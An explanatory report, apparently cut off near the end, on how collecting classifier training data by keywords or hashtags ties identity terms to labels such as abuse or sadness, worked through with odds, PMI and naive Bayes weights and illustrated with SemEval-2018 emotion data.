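# How collecting training data by keyword or hashtag passes demographic bias to text classifiers

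## How keyword-collected training sets are made

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "angry" or "abusive", to a piece of writing. Social media companies use classifiers to look for posts that break their rules, and researchers use them to measure public mood. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they gather a training set of labeled texts and an algorithm adjusts the program until its output matches those labels as closely as possible.

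A classifier has a demographic bias if its output changes with the group a text mentions, or with the writer's dialect, when the correct label stays the same. For example, it might rate "My daughter feels devastated" as sadder than "My son feels devastated". One possible source of this bias is how developers find their training posts. Many search for chosen words, hashtags, emojis or emoticons, known as query terms, often by polling (repeatedly requesting posts that contain the terms from a platform's interface). The posts in the resulting keyword-collected dataset differ from the posts people write in general, which statisticians call selection bias. The search can also change how often an identity term (a word such as "gay", "she" or "Jew" that names or signals a group) appears with a particular label.

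### Why researchers search

Developers search mainly because the content they want is rare. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) state in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label, though they do not show how they arrived at the range. To find 1,000 abusive tweets in a random sample, a team would on average have to label about 33,000 tweets if the share is 3%, and a million if it is 0.1%. Founta and colleagues collected five judgments for each tweet, so the team would need between 167,000 and five million judgments. At their starting rate of five cents for ten tweets, these would cost about $830 to $25,000. Trained annotators are slower and cost more.

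Searching for likely abuse produces datasets with a much higher share of abusive content than ordinary online traffic. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets released between 2016 and 2020 and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive. They estimated that the share in ordinary online traffic is probably less than 1%. One team built two of the 63 datasets without searching for likely abuse, and about 1% of the content in those two was abusive.

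### When the query supplies the label

The first of two common procedures is distant supervision, in which nobody reads the posts. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) defines it as a method that generates training data automatically from indicators present in the text. Read used emoticons as the indicator of sentiment in 2005, and Go and colleagues applied the idea to millions of tweets in 2009.

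The researcher picks a marker for each class, such as ":)" for positive and ":(" for negative, collects posts that contain one of them, and labels each post with the class of its marker. The researcher then deletes the markers and trains the classifier on the remaining text, as Yuan and Purver (2015) describe. If the markers were left in, a classifier could score almost perfectly on such data by detecting them alone, and would have learned little that helps with posts that lack them.

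This assumes that the marker repeats what the words convey, so that a tweet ending in ":)" would probably read as positive without it. The assumption fails when people use the marker sarcastically. During the 2016 US presidential election, according to *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events* (2017), only 43% of tweets with the hashtag #Imwithher were positive towards Hillary Clinton, and 27% used it sarcastically. When the researchers gave such hashtags to their classifier as a feature, its accuracy fell.

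Researchers accept these errors because the method is cheap at almost any scale. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict which of 64 common emojis appeared in each of 1,246 million tweets. The model then set records on eight tests of sentiment, emotion and sarcasm detection. Researchers also still use the approach for languages with little labelled text. *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) applies it to English, Sepedi and Setswana in two passes. The first pass labels tweets by the emojis they contain, and the second uses lists of words from those tweets to label the rest. Because the second pass relies on ordinary words, a neutral word that happens to accompany sad emojis could cause other tweets to be labelled negative.

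### When people supply the labels

In the second procedure, the query only finds posts. The researcher searches the platform for the query terms and gives a sample of the results to annotators, who read each post and choose a label. The organisers of SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition in detecting emotion in tweets, collected their labelled data this way. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, call the approach fairly standard and then refer to data collected by "distant supervision". They use the term more broadly than the definition above, since human readers chose the labels. This report uses "distant supervision" only when an outside signal, such as a hashtag, labels the text, and uses "keyword-collected dataset" for both procedures.

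Human annotators can correct some of the errors that would result from labeling posts by keyword alone. Davidson and colleagues (2017) collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon. Founta and colleagues report that annotators judged 6% of these tweets hateful, 77% offensive and the rest normal. If the lexicon had supplied the labels, all of them would have counted as hate speech. However, annotators cannot judge posts that the search never retrieved. If most of the posts containing the word "woman" were retrieved because they also contained an insult, careful labeling will not add the many harmless posts about women that the search missed.

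### Where query terms come from

Many teams write their own keyword list. Waseem and Hovy (2016), whose data later researchers used heavily, searched for hate-related terms and particular users, while Golbeck and colleagues (2017) drew keywords from online sources such as blocklists. Other teams use an existing lexicon such as Hatebase, to which internet users contribute terms. Researchers can also expand a short list by starting from a seed word such as "angry" and adding the other words in its thesaurus category, or its neighbours in an embedding space, a numerical map in which words from similar contexts lie close together. This adds relevant words that the team had not thought of, but it can also add words that appear in the same contexts as the seed and mean something else.

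People are poor at writing such lists from memory. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, for keywords that would pick out the tweets about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the tweets. The median participant offered eight words. Together they produced 149 different words, 66% of which came from only one person, and no two people wrote the same list. In a second run, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the median was seven words, and 59% of the words came from only one person. The participants would have recognised nearly all of each other's words as relevant but had failed to recall them, so King and colleagues propose software that mines candidate words from the texts for people to accept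 or reject.

The choice of list also changed the results. King and colleagues retrieved tweets with each of the 43 Boston lists and measured their average sentiment with a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words. Some lists produced a strongly negative average and others a fairly positive one, because words such as "explosion" and "strong" retrieve different parts of the same conversation. They note that a selection rule is guaranteed to avoid bias only if it is independent of the variables under study. Emotion and abuse researchers deliberately violate that condition by choosing query terms they expect to correlate with the label.

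A search phrase can both name a group and reflect the writer's opinion. Supporters of what people once called "gay marriage" now often write "marriage equality", which King and colleagues give as an example of how an incomplete keyword list can skew a sample. A search for only the older phrase would collect posts containing the word "gay" but miss many posts by supporters.

### Boosted random sampling

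Founta and colleagues recognised that searching for known hate words biases a dataset, so they tried a compromise. They collected all 32 million tweets that Twitter's public stream provided between 30 March and 9 April 2017, about 1% of all traffic. They removed spam, retweets that added nothing new, tweets with very little text and tweets in languages other than English, then drew a random sample from the remainder. To this they added a boosted sample of tweets that a sentiment program scored below −0.7, which is strongly negative, and that contained at least one word from Hatebase or a dictionary of swear words. The final dataset had 70,000 random tweets and 10,000 boosted ones, which crowdworkers labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal.

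This method is called boosted random sampling. Unlike a pure keyword search, it collected seven in eight tweets regardless of the words they contained, so ordinary uses of an identity term had a fair chance of appearing. The boosted part, which supplies most of the abuse, still depends on a list of offensive words, so Founta and colleagues go too far in calling the dataset unbiased.

The paper's figures allow an estimate of how much abusive and hateful content came from the boosted sample. The abusive and hateful labels together received 18.5% of all judgments, equivalent to 14,800 tweets. In a side comparison of 10,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets, abusive and hateful tweets from the random sample made up about 4%. That must mean 4% of the 20,000 tweets combined, or about 8% of the random ones. If only 4% of random tweets were abusive or hateful, the dataset's 70,000 random tweets would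 include 2,800 of them, and the other 12,000 would have to fit among 10,000 boosted tweets. At 8%, the boosted tweets supplied roughly 9,200 of the 14,800, or three in five. The 8% rate is well above the 3% at the top of the paper's own range. A broad definition probably explains some of the gap, since "abusive" included profanity that merely showed intense emotion. At 8%, 12,500 random tweets would have been enough to yield 1,000 examples.

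A related design records how far the sample departs from the population, so that weights can correct for the difference. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) began with tweets drawn uniformly from Twitter's full stream. For one sample, the researchers took 500 tweets that automatic tools had flagged as likely abuse and 500 from the rest, and they recorded a weight for each tweet. If flagged tweets form 5% of the population but half of the sample, each flagged tweet counts as 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and each of the others as 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The weighted sample then has the same proportions as the population. This correction works because every tweet had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct for the posts missing from a keyword-collected dataset, because posts without any query term had no chance of selection.

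### What dataset builders do now

Keyword search remains the most common sampling method. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. Builders used keywords or hashtags to sample 73 of them (54%). For 26 datasets, they collected posts on pages or to accounts that attract hate, and for 25 they collected posts by particular users. For seven, they relied on an existing model's scores. These counts overlap because the builders of 47 datasets combined methods, sometimes requiring a post to meet every criterion and sometimes only one. The survey covers datasets from all years up to early 2025, so it describes the available training data better than it describes recent practice.

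Datasets have become slightly less dependent on Twitter, now X. It supplied data for 39 of the 63 datasets (62%) in Vidgen and Derczynski's review and for 70 of the 135 (52%) in Wang and colleagues', although the two reviews had different inclusion rules.

### How a classifier scores a sentence, and how researchers test it

The simplest classifier that can pick up a bias from such data is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. It gives each single word, or unigram, a weight learned from the training set, and adds up the weights of the words present:

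score = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here b is a constant starting value and each w is the weight of one word in the text. In an invented example, a model of anger has a starting value of 0.10 and weights of 0.00 for "my", 0.06 for "sister", 0.04 for "feels" and 0.45 for "angry". "My sister feels angry" scores 0.65. If "brother" has a weight of 0.01, "My brother feels angry" scores 0.60. The difference of 0.05 comes entirely from the weights of "sister" and "brother", and it would be the same in any other sentence where one replaced the other.

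In a template test, the tester writes a sentence with a gap, fills the gap with different identity terms or names, and compares the model's scores. Since nothing else changes, any difference comes from the model's treatment of the term. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built 8,640 test sentences from eleven templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four do not, as in "I saw my mom in the market". They filled the gap with matched phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad", or with first names associated with African Americans or European Americans. For names, they compared group averages so that one unusual name could not determine the result. The design gave 1,584 comparisons by gender and 144 by race for each system. A template test does not identify the source of a difference, which may be the labelled posts or other resources such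 as word embeddings and emotion lexicons.

Researchers studying abuse detection often look at false positives, which are harmless texts that the classifier flags. False positives usually make up a larger share of flags in use than in testing, because abuse is rarer in use than in typical test data. For example, if a classifier catches 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 91% of its flags would be correct on data with 36.7% abuse, the average in Vidgen and Derczynski's review. If only 1% of posts were abusive, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

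The false positive equality difference (FPED) measures how unevenly those errors fall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of harmless texts flagged, divided by the number of all harmless texts. The tester computes it for the whole test set and again for the texts that mention each group g, then adds up the gaps:

FPED = Σ_g | FPR − FPR_g |

If the overall false positive rate is 10%, and the rates for texts mentioning gay people, Muslims and women are 30%, 18% and 8%, the FPED is 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.30. A value of zero means every group has the overall rate. The sum tends to grow as the tester adds groups, so two FPED values are comparable only if they cover the same groups. Because the FPED adds absolute differences, it doesn't show whether a group's rate is above or below the overall rate. In this example, the classifier flags harmless texts about women less often than average,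 and that gap still raises the total.

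## How a query and a label can tie a demographic word to a class

Suppose people on a platform use two words equally often, and the same small share of the posts containing each word is abusive. A keyword search can still produce a dataset in which one word appears mostly in abuse and the other mostly in harmless posts. The size of this difference depends on which posts the search retrieves and who or what labels them.

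### The effect of the query

Let w be a word and Y a post's true class, with Y = 1 if the post belongs to the class the developers want to detect, such as abuse, and Y = 0 otherwise. S = 1 means the post entered the dataset. P(Y=1 | w) is the probability that a post containing w belongs to the class being detected. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1/99.

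Bayes' rule gives the probability that a post in the dataset is abusive, given that it contains w:

P(Y=1 | w, S=1) = P(S=1 | Y=1, w) × P(Y=1 | w) / P(S=1 | w)

The same rule with Y = 0 gives the probability that the post is harmless. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(S=1 | w) and leaves the odds:

P(Y=1 | w, S=1) / P(Y=0 | w, S=1) = [P(Y=1 | w) / P(Y=0 | w)] × [P(S=1 | Y=1, w) / P(S=1 | Y=0, w)]

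Among posts containing a demographic word w, the odds that a post is abusive in the dataset equal the odds in the population multiplied by a selection ratio. This ratio is the chance that the search retrieves an abusive post containing w divided by the chance that it retrieves a harmless post containing w. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the dataset has the same odds as the population.

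In this invented example, an identity term and a neutral word each occur in 10,000 posts, and 1% of each set is abusive. The query retrieves 60% of the abusive posts that contain the identity term and 10% of those that contain the neutral word. It retrieves 0.5% of the harmless posts in each set.

| | Identity term | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts on the platform | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts on the platform | 9,900 | 9,900 |
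| Abusive posts retrieved | 60 | 10 |
| Harmless posts retrieved | about 50 | about 50 |
| Abusive share on the platform | 1% | 1% |
| Abusive share in the dataset | 55% | 17% |

The selection ratio is 0.60/0.005 = 120 for the identity term and 0.10/0.005 = 20 for the neutral word. Multiplying each by 1/99 gives odds of 1.21 and 0.20, which convert to the 55% and 17% in the table.

Collecting more posts with the same query would not close the gap. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, prove this for a simple model of biased collection. A person draws examples from a population in which half of those containing a certain word are positive, and with probability r discards each negative example that contains the word. Among the remaining examples with the word, the positive share rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). The odds formula gives the same answer, since the population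 odds are 1 and the selection ratio is 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the share is two thirds, and collecting more examples only makes the estimate of that share more precise.

Epidemiologists use the same relation to compare two groups of patients. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) compares deaths among users of two kinds of inhaler who were in hospital with COVID-19. Some severely ill patients never reached hospital, so the hospital records were a selected sample. The standard correction divides the observed odds ratio (the odds of death in one group over the odds in the other) by the ratio of the two groups' selection ratios. In the invented example, the odds of abuse in the dataset are six times as high for the identity term as for the neutral word. The selection ratios also differ by a factor of six,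 so dividing 6 by 6 gives the population's odds ratio of 1.

Researchers rarely know the selection ratios. Bokern and colleagues knew how many patients had died outside hospital but not how many had recovered outside it, so they tried four assumptions, and the corrected odds ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.28. The builder of a keyword-collected dataset knows less, because the search returns no count of the abusive and harmless posts it missed. The dataset shows only the product of the population odds and the selection ratio. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one set of 159,686 comments, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" were toxic, against 9.6% of all comments. The odds of being toxic are about 13 times as high for comments containing "gay" as for all comments, but these figures alone cannot show how much of that comes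 from how people use the word and how much from how the builders chose the comments.

### From odds to a classifier's weight

Researchers often measure the tie between a word and a class by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, Y=1) = log [ P(w, Y=1) / (P(w) × P(Y=1)) ] = log [ P(Y=1 | w) / P(Y=1) ]

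In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, Church and Hanks applied pointwise mutual information (PMI) to pairs of words. They found, for example, that "off" followed "set" in news text almost 64 times as often as expected by chance. In *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) replaced the second word with a class. They ranked words by their PMI with the abusive class to find the words most typical of abuse in each dataset.

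Suppose 20% of all posts in the invented dataset are abusive. With natural logarithms, the identity term's PMI with abuse is log(0.55/0.20), or about 1.0, and the neutral word's is log(0.17/0.20), or about −0.2. If 1% of all posts on the platform are abusive, both words have a PMI of zero there.

PMI is closely related to the weight of a unigram in a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words in a post as independent of one another once the class is known. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, set each weight to the logarithm of the word's relative frequency in one class over its relative frequency in the other. Apart from a small adjustment for unseen words and a constant shared by all words, that makes

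weight of w = log [ P(w | Y=1) / P(w | Y=0) ] = PMI(w, Y=1) − PMI(w, Y=0)

Naive Bayes is simple, but it was competitive on short texts. On single-sentence movie reviews, Wang and Manning's classifier scored 77.9 with unigrams, while a support vector machine, a standard and more elaborate method, scored 76.2.

Combining this weight with the odds formula shows exactly what the query adds:

weight in the dataset = weight in the population + log [ selection ratio for w / selection ratio for all posts ]

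In the example, abuse makes up 1% of posts on the platform and 20% of the dataset, so the selection ratio for all posts is (1/4)/(1/99), or about 25. The identity term's weight rises from 0 to log(120/25), or about 1.6, and the neutral word's weight falls from 0 to log(20/25), or about −0.2. Replacing the neutral word with the identity term therefore multiplies the classifier's odds of abuse by six, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. Logistic regression, another common method, fits all the weights together and can assign part of the association to other words in the same posts, so its weights will not match these exactly.

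The second term of the formula is zero if the selection ratio is the same for every word, so oversampling abuse is not a problem in itself. Political scientists who study war also oversample, because war is as rare among pairs of countries as abuse is among tweets. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) describe 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. They show that a researcher can collect every war and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, correct for the oversampling, and lose little precision. They warn about samples that differ in something besides the outcome. If a study takes all its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole country, the two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A query for insults causes a similar problem when it retrieves abuse of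 one group more readily than abuse of another.

PMI can mislead when words are rare. A word that occurs in only one post of the invented dataset, an abusive one, has a PMI of log(1/0.20), or 1.6, which is higher than the identity term's. But one post in five is abusive, so the word had a 20% chance of landing in one by luck. Church and Hanks left out pairs that occurred together five times or fewer for this reason. Gardner and colleagues instead use a significance test that takes the number of occurrences into account:

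z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. With p₀ set to the dataset's 20%, the identity term has a z of about 9, far beyond what chance would produce, while the neutral word's z of about −0.6 is well within the range expected by chance.

PMI also depends on how common the word and the label are. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, holds the odds ratio at 16 and varies only the frequencies. Two events that each have a probability of one half occur together 1.6 times as often as they would by chance, while two that each have a probability of one in 1,000 do so about 15.5 times as often. A word's PMI with abuse therefore cannot be compared directly between datasets with different shares of abuse. If 35%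 of posts are abusive, even a word that occurs only in abusive posts appears in them less than three times as often as it would by chance. If 14% are abusive, the limit is about seven times. Comparing the rank order of words avoids this problem, but not the problem of rare words.

### Three ways the search creates the tie

When a query includes an identity term, a classifier may learn to associate that term with either abusive or harmless posts. A team that searches for "women" and keeps every result retrieves abusive and harmless posts at the same rate, so the selection ratio is 1. If the rest of the dataset comes from searches for insults, "women" will be associated with harmless posts. The word becomes associated with abuse when the query is a phrase or hashtag that people use mainly to attack the group or argue about it. Waseem and Hovy's 17 query terms included the hashtag #WomenAgainstFeminism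 and the word "gamergate", the name of a dispute about women and video games. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) reports that the hashtag correlated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. A program would extend the hashtag's association with abuse to the word "women" only if it splits hashtags into words.

More often, the query is for something else, and the identity term appears in the abusive posts it retrieves. In the worked example, this raises the share of abusive posts retrieved to 60%. The clearest measurement concerns ordinary words. Waseem and Hovy's data contain many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those tweets are sexist. Wiegand and colleagues found that "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words with the highest PMI with abuse. Swear words and insults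 filled the top ranks in Founta and colleagues' mostly random sample of tweets. Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 randomly sampled tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, and at most 5% were abusive.

Identity terms and names can also become tied to a class. In a dataset by Warner and Hirschberg (2012), almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In one by Kumar and colleagues (2018), common Arabic names such as Nahid correlated strongly with abuse. Kumar and colleagues had picked Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse, so choosing topics can create such ties without any keyword search.

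The search can also create a tie by missing harmless posts. Suppose the query consists of swear words and retrieves 60% of the abusive posts containing "traffic", the same share as for the identity term. Drivers often swear about traffic without abusing anyone, so the query also retrieves 5% of the harmless posts containing "traffic", ten times the rate for the identity term. The selection ratio for "traffic" is then 0.60/0.05 = 12, and only 11% of the dataset's posts containing "traffic" are abusive, against 55% for the identity term. Since the query finds the same share of abusive posts for both words, the whole difference comes from harmless posts about the group, which rarely contain swear words and so rarely enter the dataset.

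### Why the full text does not prevent the bias

A keyword query selects posts by their text alone. If two posts have exactly the same text, the search retrieves both or neither, whatever their class. For any text x that the search can retrieve, it follows that

P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = P(Y=1 | x)

Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. The equation holds in the worked example, even though the abusive share of posts with the identity term rose from 1% to 55%. Posts with both the identity term and a query term were just as likely to be abusive before the search as after it. The share rose because the search left out posts that had the identity term but no query term.

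If the equation holds, selection bias would not affect a classifier that used the whole text correctly. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, reached that conclusion for logistic regression, which estimates P(Y=1 | x) directly, but not for naive Bayes, which combines separate estimates for each feature. Zadrozny tested both on a standard income dataset after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set. As the training set grew, logistic regression came to perform as well as a version trained on an unbiased sample, while the error rate of naive Bayes rose.

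The result for logistic regression holds only if the model can express the true relation between input and label. Fan, Davidson and colleagues point out in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier’s Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, a reply that Zadrozny co-wrote, that the earlier paper assumed this without stating it. When the model can't express the true relation, selection can affect logistic regression too. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that a model that is too simple may fit the data well only in some regions of the input, so the regions with the most training examples determine where it fits.

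A unigram model is too simple to capture how an identity term's link to abuse depends on the other words in a post. Suppose the query term is "disgusting". A post with "disgusting" and an identity term is often abuse, whereas a post with "disgusting" and "kitchen" is usually a complaint about a kitchen. In posts without "disgusting", the identity term may be almost unrelated to abuse, but the model gives it the same weight there. If "disgusting" was the only query term, every training post contains it, so the model cannot learn what difference the word makes.

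A model that can represent combinations of words still has too little data, because almost every post is unique. Fan and colleagues note that a classifier that used every feature of such examples could only memorise them. To classify new posts, it has to rely on only some of the features, and the equation for the full text does not carry over to a subset of them, such as whether the post contains an identity term.

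Even unlimited data from the same query would leave out the kind of post the classifier will mostly be used on. Zadrozny's argument holds only if every possible input has some chance of selection, but posts without a query term have none. In the worked example, the search missed 9,890 posts containing the identity term, of which 40 (0.4%) were abusive, and 9,940 posts containing the neutral word, of which 90 (0.9%) were abusive. Among the missed posts, the identity term is a weaker sign of abuse than the neutral word, the opposite of what the training set shows. A flexible model could in principle learn that the identity term matters only in posts that also contain a query term, but nothing in the training set would favour that rule over one in which the term always matters.

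Zhang and colleagues instead describe a prejudiced process that selects posts only by their label and the identity term they contain. If that were true, the harmless posts containing "gay" in the dataset would be a random sample of all harmless posts containing "gay". A query breaks this assumption because every harmless post it retrieves contains a query term. Giving the harmless posts more weight in training, as Zhang and colleagues propose, can therefore restore their share but can't add the kinds of harmless post that the query never retrieves.

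### What labelling adds

Annotators sometimes choose the wrong label, and their errors can depend on the words in the post. Let m be the share of abusive posts containing w that they label harmless (the miss rate), and f the share of harmless posts containing w that they label abusive (the false positive rate). If a is the true abusive share of the posts with w in the dataset, then

labelled share = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

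Annotators could have a higher f for an identity term if they associate the group it names with conflict. They could also have a higher f for a dialect they misread, as researchers have found with African American English.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that annotators miss 10% of abusive posts with either word. They wrongly label as abusive 20% of the harmless posts with the identity term, but only 5% of those with the neutral word. For the identity term, they label 54 of the 60 abusive posts and about 10 of the 50 harmless ones as abusive, which raises the share labelled abusive from 55% to 58%. For the neutral word, they label 9 of the 10 abusive posts and two or three of the 50 harmless ones as abusive, which raises the share from 17% to 19%. The annotators are four times as likely to mislabel a harmless post if it has the identity term, but their errors widen the gap between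 the two words by only about one percentage point, because the query left few harmless posts to mislabel.

If a team skipped annotation and labelled every retrieved post abusive, the abusive share would be 100% for both words. Perfect annotators would move the query's false hits, roughly 50 harmless posts for each word, out of the abusive class, but this would lower the shares only to 55% and 17%. For the identity term to have the same 1% share as on the platform, the dataset would need 5,940 harmless posts containing it alongside the 60 abusive ones. It has about 50, and relabelling cannot add more.

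### When the hashtag is the label

In strict distant supervision, a hashtag both selects the post and labels it. Suppose that a team collects posts with #sad and #happy, and ignores the few that have both. The odds that a post containing w has the label "sad" are

P(#sad | w) / P(#happy | w)

This expression does not include the true class Y. The classifier learns which hashtag people attach to posts containing the word, and that hashtag can differ from what the posts express even when everyone uses the hashtags sincerely.

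In another invented example, "daughter" and "son" each occur in 200 sad posts and 200 happy ones. People add #happy to 10% of the happy posts with either word, but they add #sad to 15% of the sad posts with "daughter" and only 5% of those with "son". A dataset collected by these hashtags contains 30 sad and 20 happy posts with "daughter" (60% sad), and 10 sad and 20 happy posts with "son" (33% sad). In the population, both shares are 50%. Every label in the dataset is correct, so annotators could not improve the labels.

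If the hashtags are deleted before training, 60% of the posts containing "daughter" are still labeled sad. Deletion also removes the protection that the full text offered in theory. Zadrozny notes that the classifier's input has to include everything that affected selection, and the deleted hashtags affected selection. Even a perfect model of the remaining text would learn how likely its writer was to choose #sad, given that they added either #sad or #happy.

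An experiment by Wiegand and colleagues suggests how much of the association remains after the query terms are deleted. They removed Waseem and Hovy's 17 query terms from the text and retrained their classifier. Its F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed abuse against false alarms, fell from 80.5 to 76.3. When they instead removed 25 words that they judged unrelated to abuse, such as "football" and "announcer", the score fell further, to 74.7. The words that accompanied the query terms thus mattered at least as much to the classifier as the query terms did. Annotators had labelled those tweets, so the effect of deletion could be larger or smaller when the hashtag also supplies the label.

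### Where the two stages fit among the sources of bias

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, divide the origins of bias in language systems into four. Selection bias comes from unrepresentative data and label bias from wrong labels. Semantic bias comes from word embeddings trained on other text, and overamplification occurs when a model exaggerates a difference in its training data. They define each as a gap between the distribution in use, Q, and an ideal distribution, P. With A for a human attribute such as age, s for the source data and t for the population where the model will work, the definitions of the first two are:

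selection bias: Q(A_s) differs from P(A_t)

label bias: Q(Y_s | A_s) differs from P(Y_s | A_s)

In these definitions, A describes the people who wrote the text. Shah and colleagues' main example of selection bias is grammar-analysis programs trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, which work best on the writing of middle-aged white men. A dataset collected by keyword could have representative writers and still tie "Muslim" to abuse, so here A has to stand for the words in the post.

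That substitution alone is not enough, because the formula for selection bias compares only how often each attribute occurs. In the worked example, a team could randomly discard posts with the identity term until the dataset had 60 posts with each word. The two words would then be equally frequent, as they are on the platform, but the abusive shares would still be about 55% and 17%. A suitable test must compare the joint distribution of word and class, Q(Y_s, A_s), with P(Y_t, A_t). Shah and colleagues warn that balancing a dataset by age can tie a label to an age group. They cite models meant to distinguish post-traumatic stress disorder from depression that had mainly learned differences in age and gender.

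Shah and colleagues also cross the two kinds of bias, asking whether the sample is representative and whether the labels are correct. The worked example fills in all four combinations, with the error rates for annotators given above:

| Sample | Labels | Identity term labelled abusive | Neutral word labelled abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct | 1% | 1% |
| Random | With errors | 21% | 6% |
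| From the query | Correct | 55% | 17% |
| From the query | With errors | 58% | 19% |

The same annotators introduce far more false labels of abuse in the random sample, where 99% of the posts are harmless. Among the 10,000 posts with the identity term, a false positive rate of 20% produces 1,980 false labels of abuse, compared with 90 correct ones. Replacing the query with random sampling removes the selection bias but makes the dataset more vulnerable to labeling errors that depend on the identity term.

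Overamplification can widen any of these gaps. Shah and colleagues cite an image-captioning dataset in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women, while models trained on it predicted women 63% of the time. The effect is larger when a classifier must choose one class and has little other information. If the identity term is the only informative word in a post, a classifier trained on the query's data with correct labels would estimate a 55% chance of abuse, matching the rate in that data. With the neutral word, it would estimate 17%, again matching the data. It would therefore flag all such posts with the identity term and none with the neutral word.

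How much of a gap counts as bias depends on the ideal distribution, which Shah and colleagues leave to the user. The user could choose the distribution in the actual population. Zhang and colleagues instead assume an ideal world in which identity terms are independent of the label. Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that, in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label, not even "amazing" in a film review. In the worked example, the population matches Zhang and colleagues' ideal, since 1% of the posts with either word are abusive. The two would differ if abusers targeted one group more, so that 3% of the posts with its name were abusive. A random sample with perfect labels would then reflect the population but still teach the classifier to associate the name with abuse. This association could make the classifier more accurate overall, but it would also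 make it more likely to mislabel the other 97% of posts with the name, which mention the group without abusing anyone.

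## Emotion data and the unigram baseline

SemEval-2018 Task 1, the emotion competition mentioned earlier, is a real example of the process that the last section illustrated with invented numbers. Teams built programs that read a tweet and estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly its writer felt anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive the writer felt (valence). The organisers found the tweets mainly by searching for emotion words, paid people to score them, and tested the programs for gender and race bias. They also trained a baseline program using only the single words in those tweets, without word embeddings or emotion lexicons, so any bias in it must have come from the tweets, their scores or chance.

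### How the organisers collected the tweets

The organisers collected the English tweets in two rounds, in 2016 and 2017. The official training sets contain only tweets from 2016 (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018, *SemEval-2018 Task 1*), so that round matters most for what a program could learn.

In *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) describe the 2016 round, which produced the EmoInt dataset. For each emotion, they took 50 to 100 query terms from *Roget's Thesaurus*, under the categories "resentment", "fear", "cheerfulness" and "dejection". The anger terms included "mad", "miffed" and "antagonism", and the sadness terms included "devastated", "down" and "grief". They collected matching tweets from Twitter for three weeks from 22 November 2016 and discarded retweets and tweets with links. They kept at most 50 tweets per query term,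 and at most one tweet per writer for each term, so that no common word or prolific writer would dominate.

The limit of 50 tweets per word makes tweets with rarer words more likely to enter the dataset. Suppose a search retrieves 10,000 tweets with "mad" and 100 with "antagonism". Keeping 50 of each retains 0.5% of the first group and 50% of the second, so a tweet with "antagonism" is 100 times as likely to be included. If people use the rarer word more often when writing about men, the limit also raises the share of the dataset's tweets that mention men.

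The finished EmoInt dataset has 7,097 tweets, ranging from 1,533 for sadness to 2,252 for fear. Of these, 1,030 end with a query term as a hashtag, and another 1,030 are copies of those tweets without the hashtag. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *Emotion Intensities in Tweets*, used the pairs to measure how the hashtag affects the intensity score. Removing it lowered the average score from 0.58 to 0.47, although the score rose for 18% of the pairs.

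The dataset contains both the originals and the copies, so a word such as "brother" in one of these tweets counts twice. The copies make up 20% of the fear tweets but only 6% of the sadness tweets.

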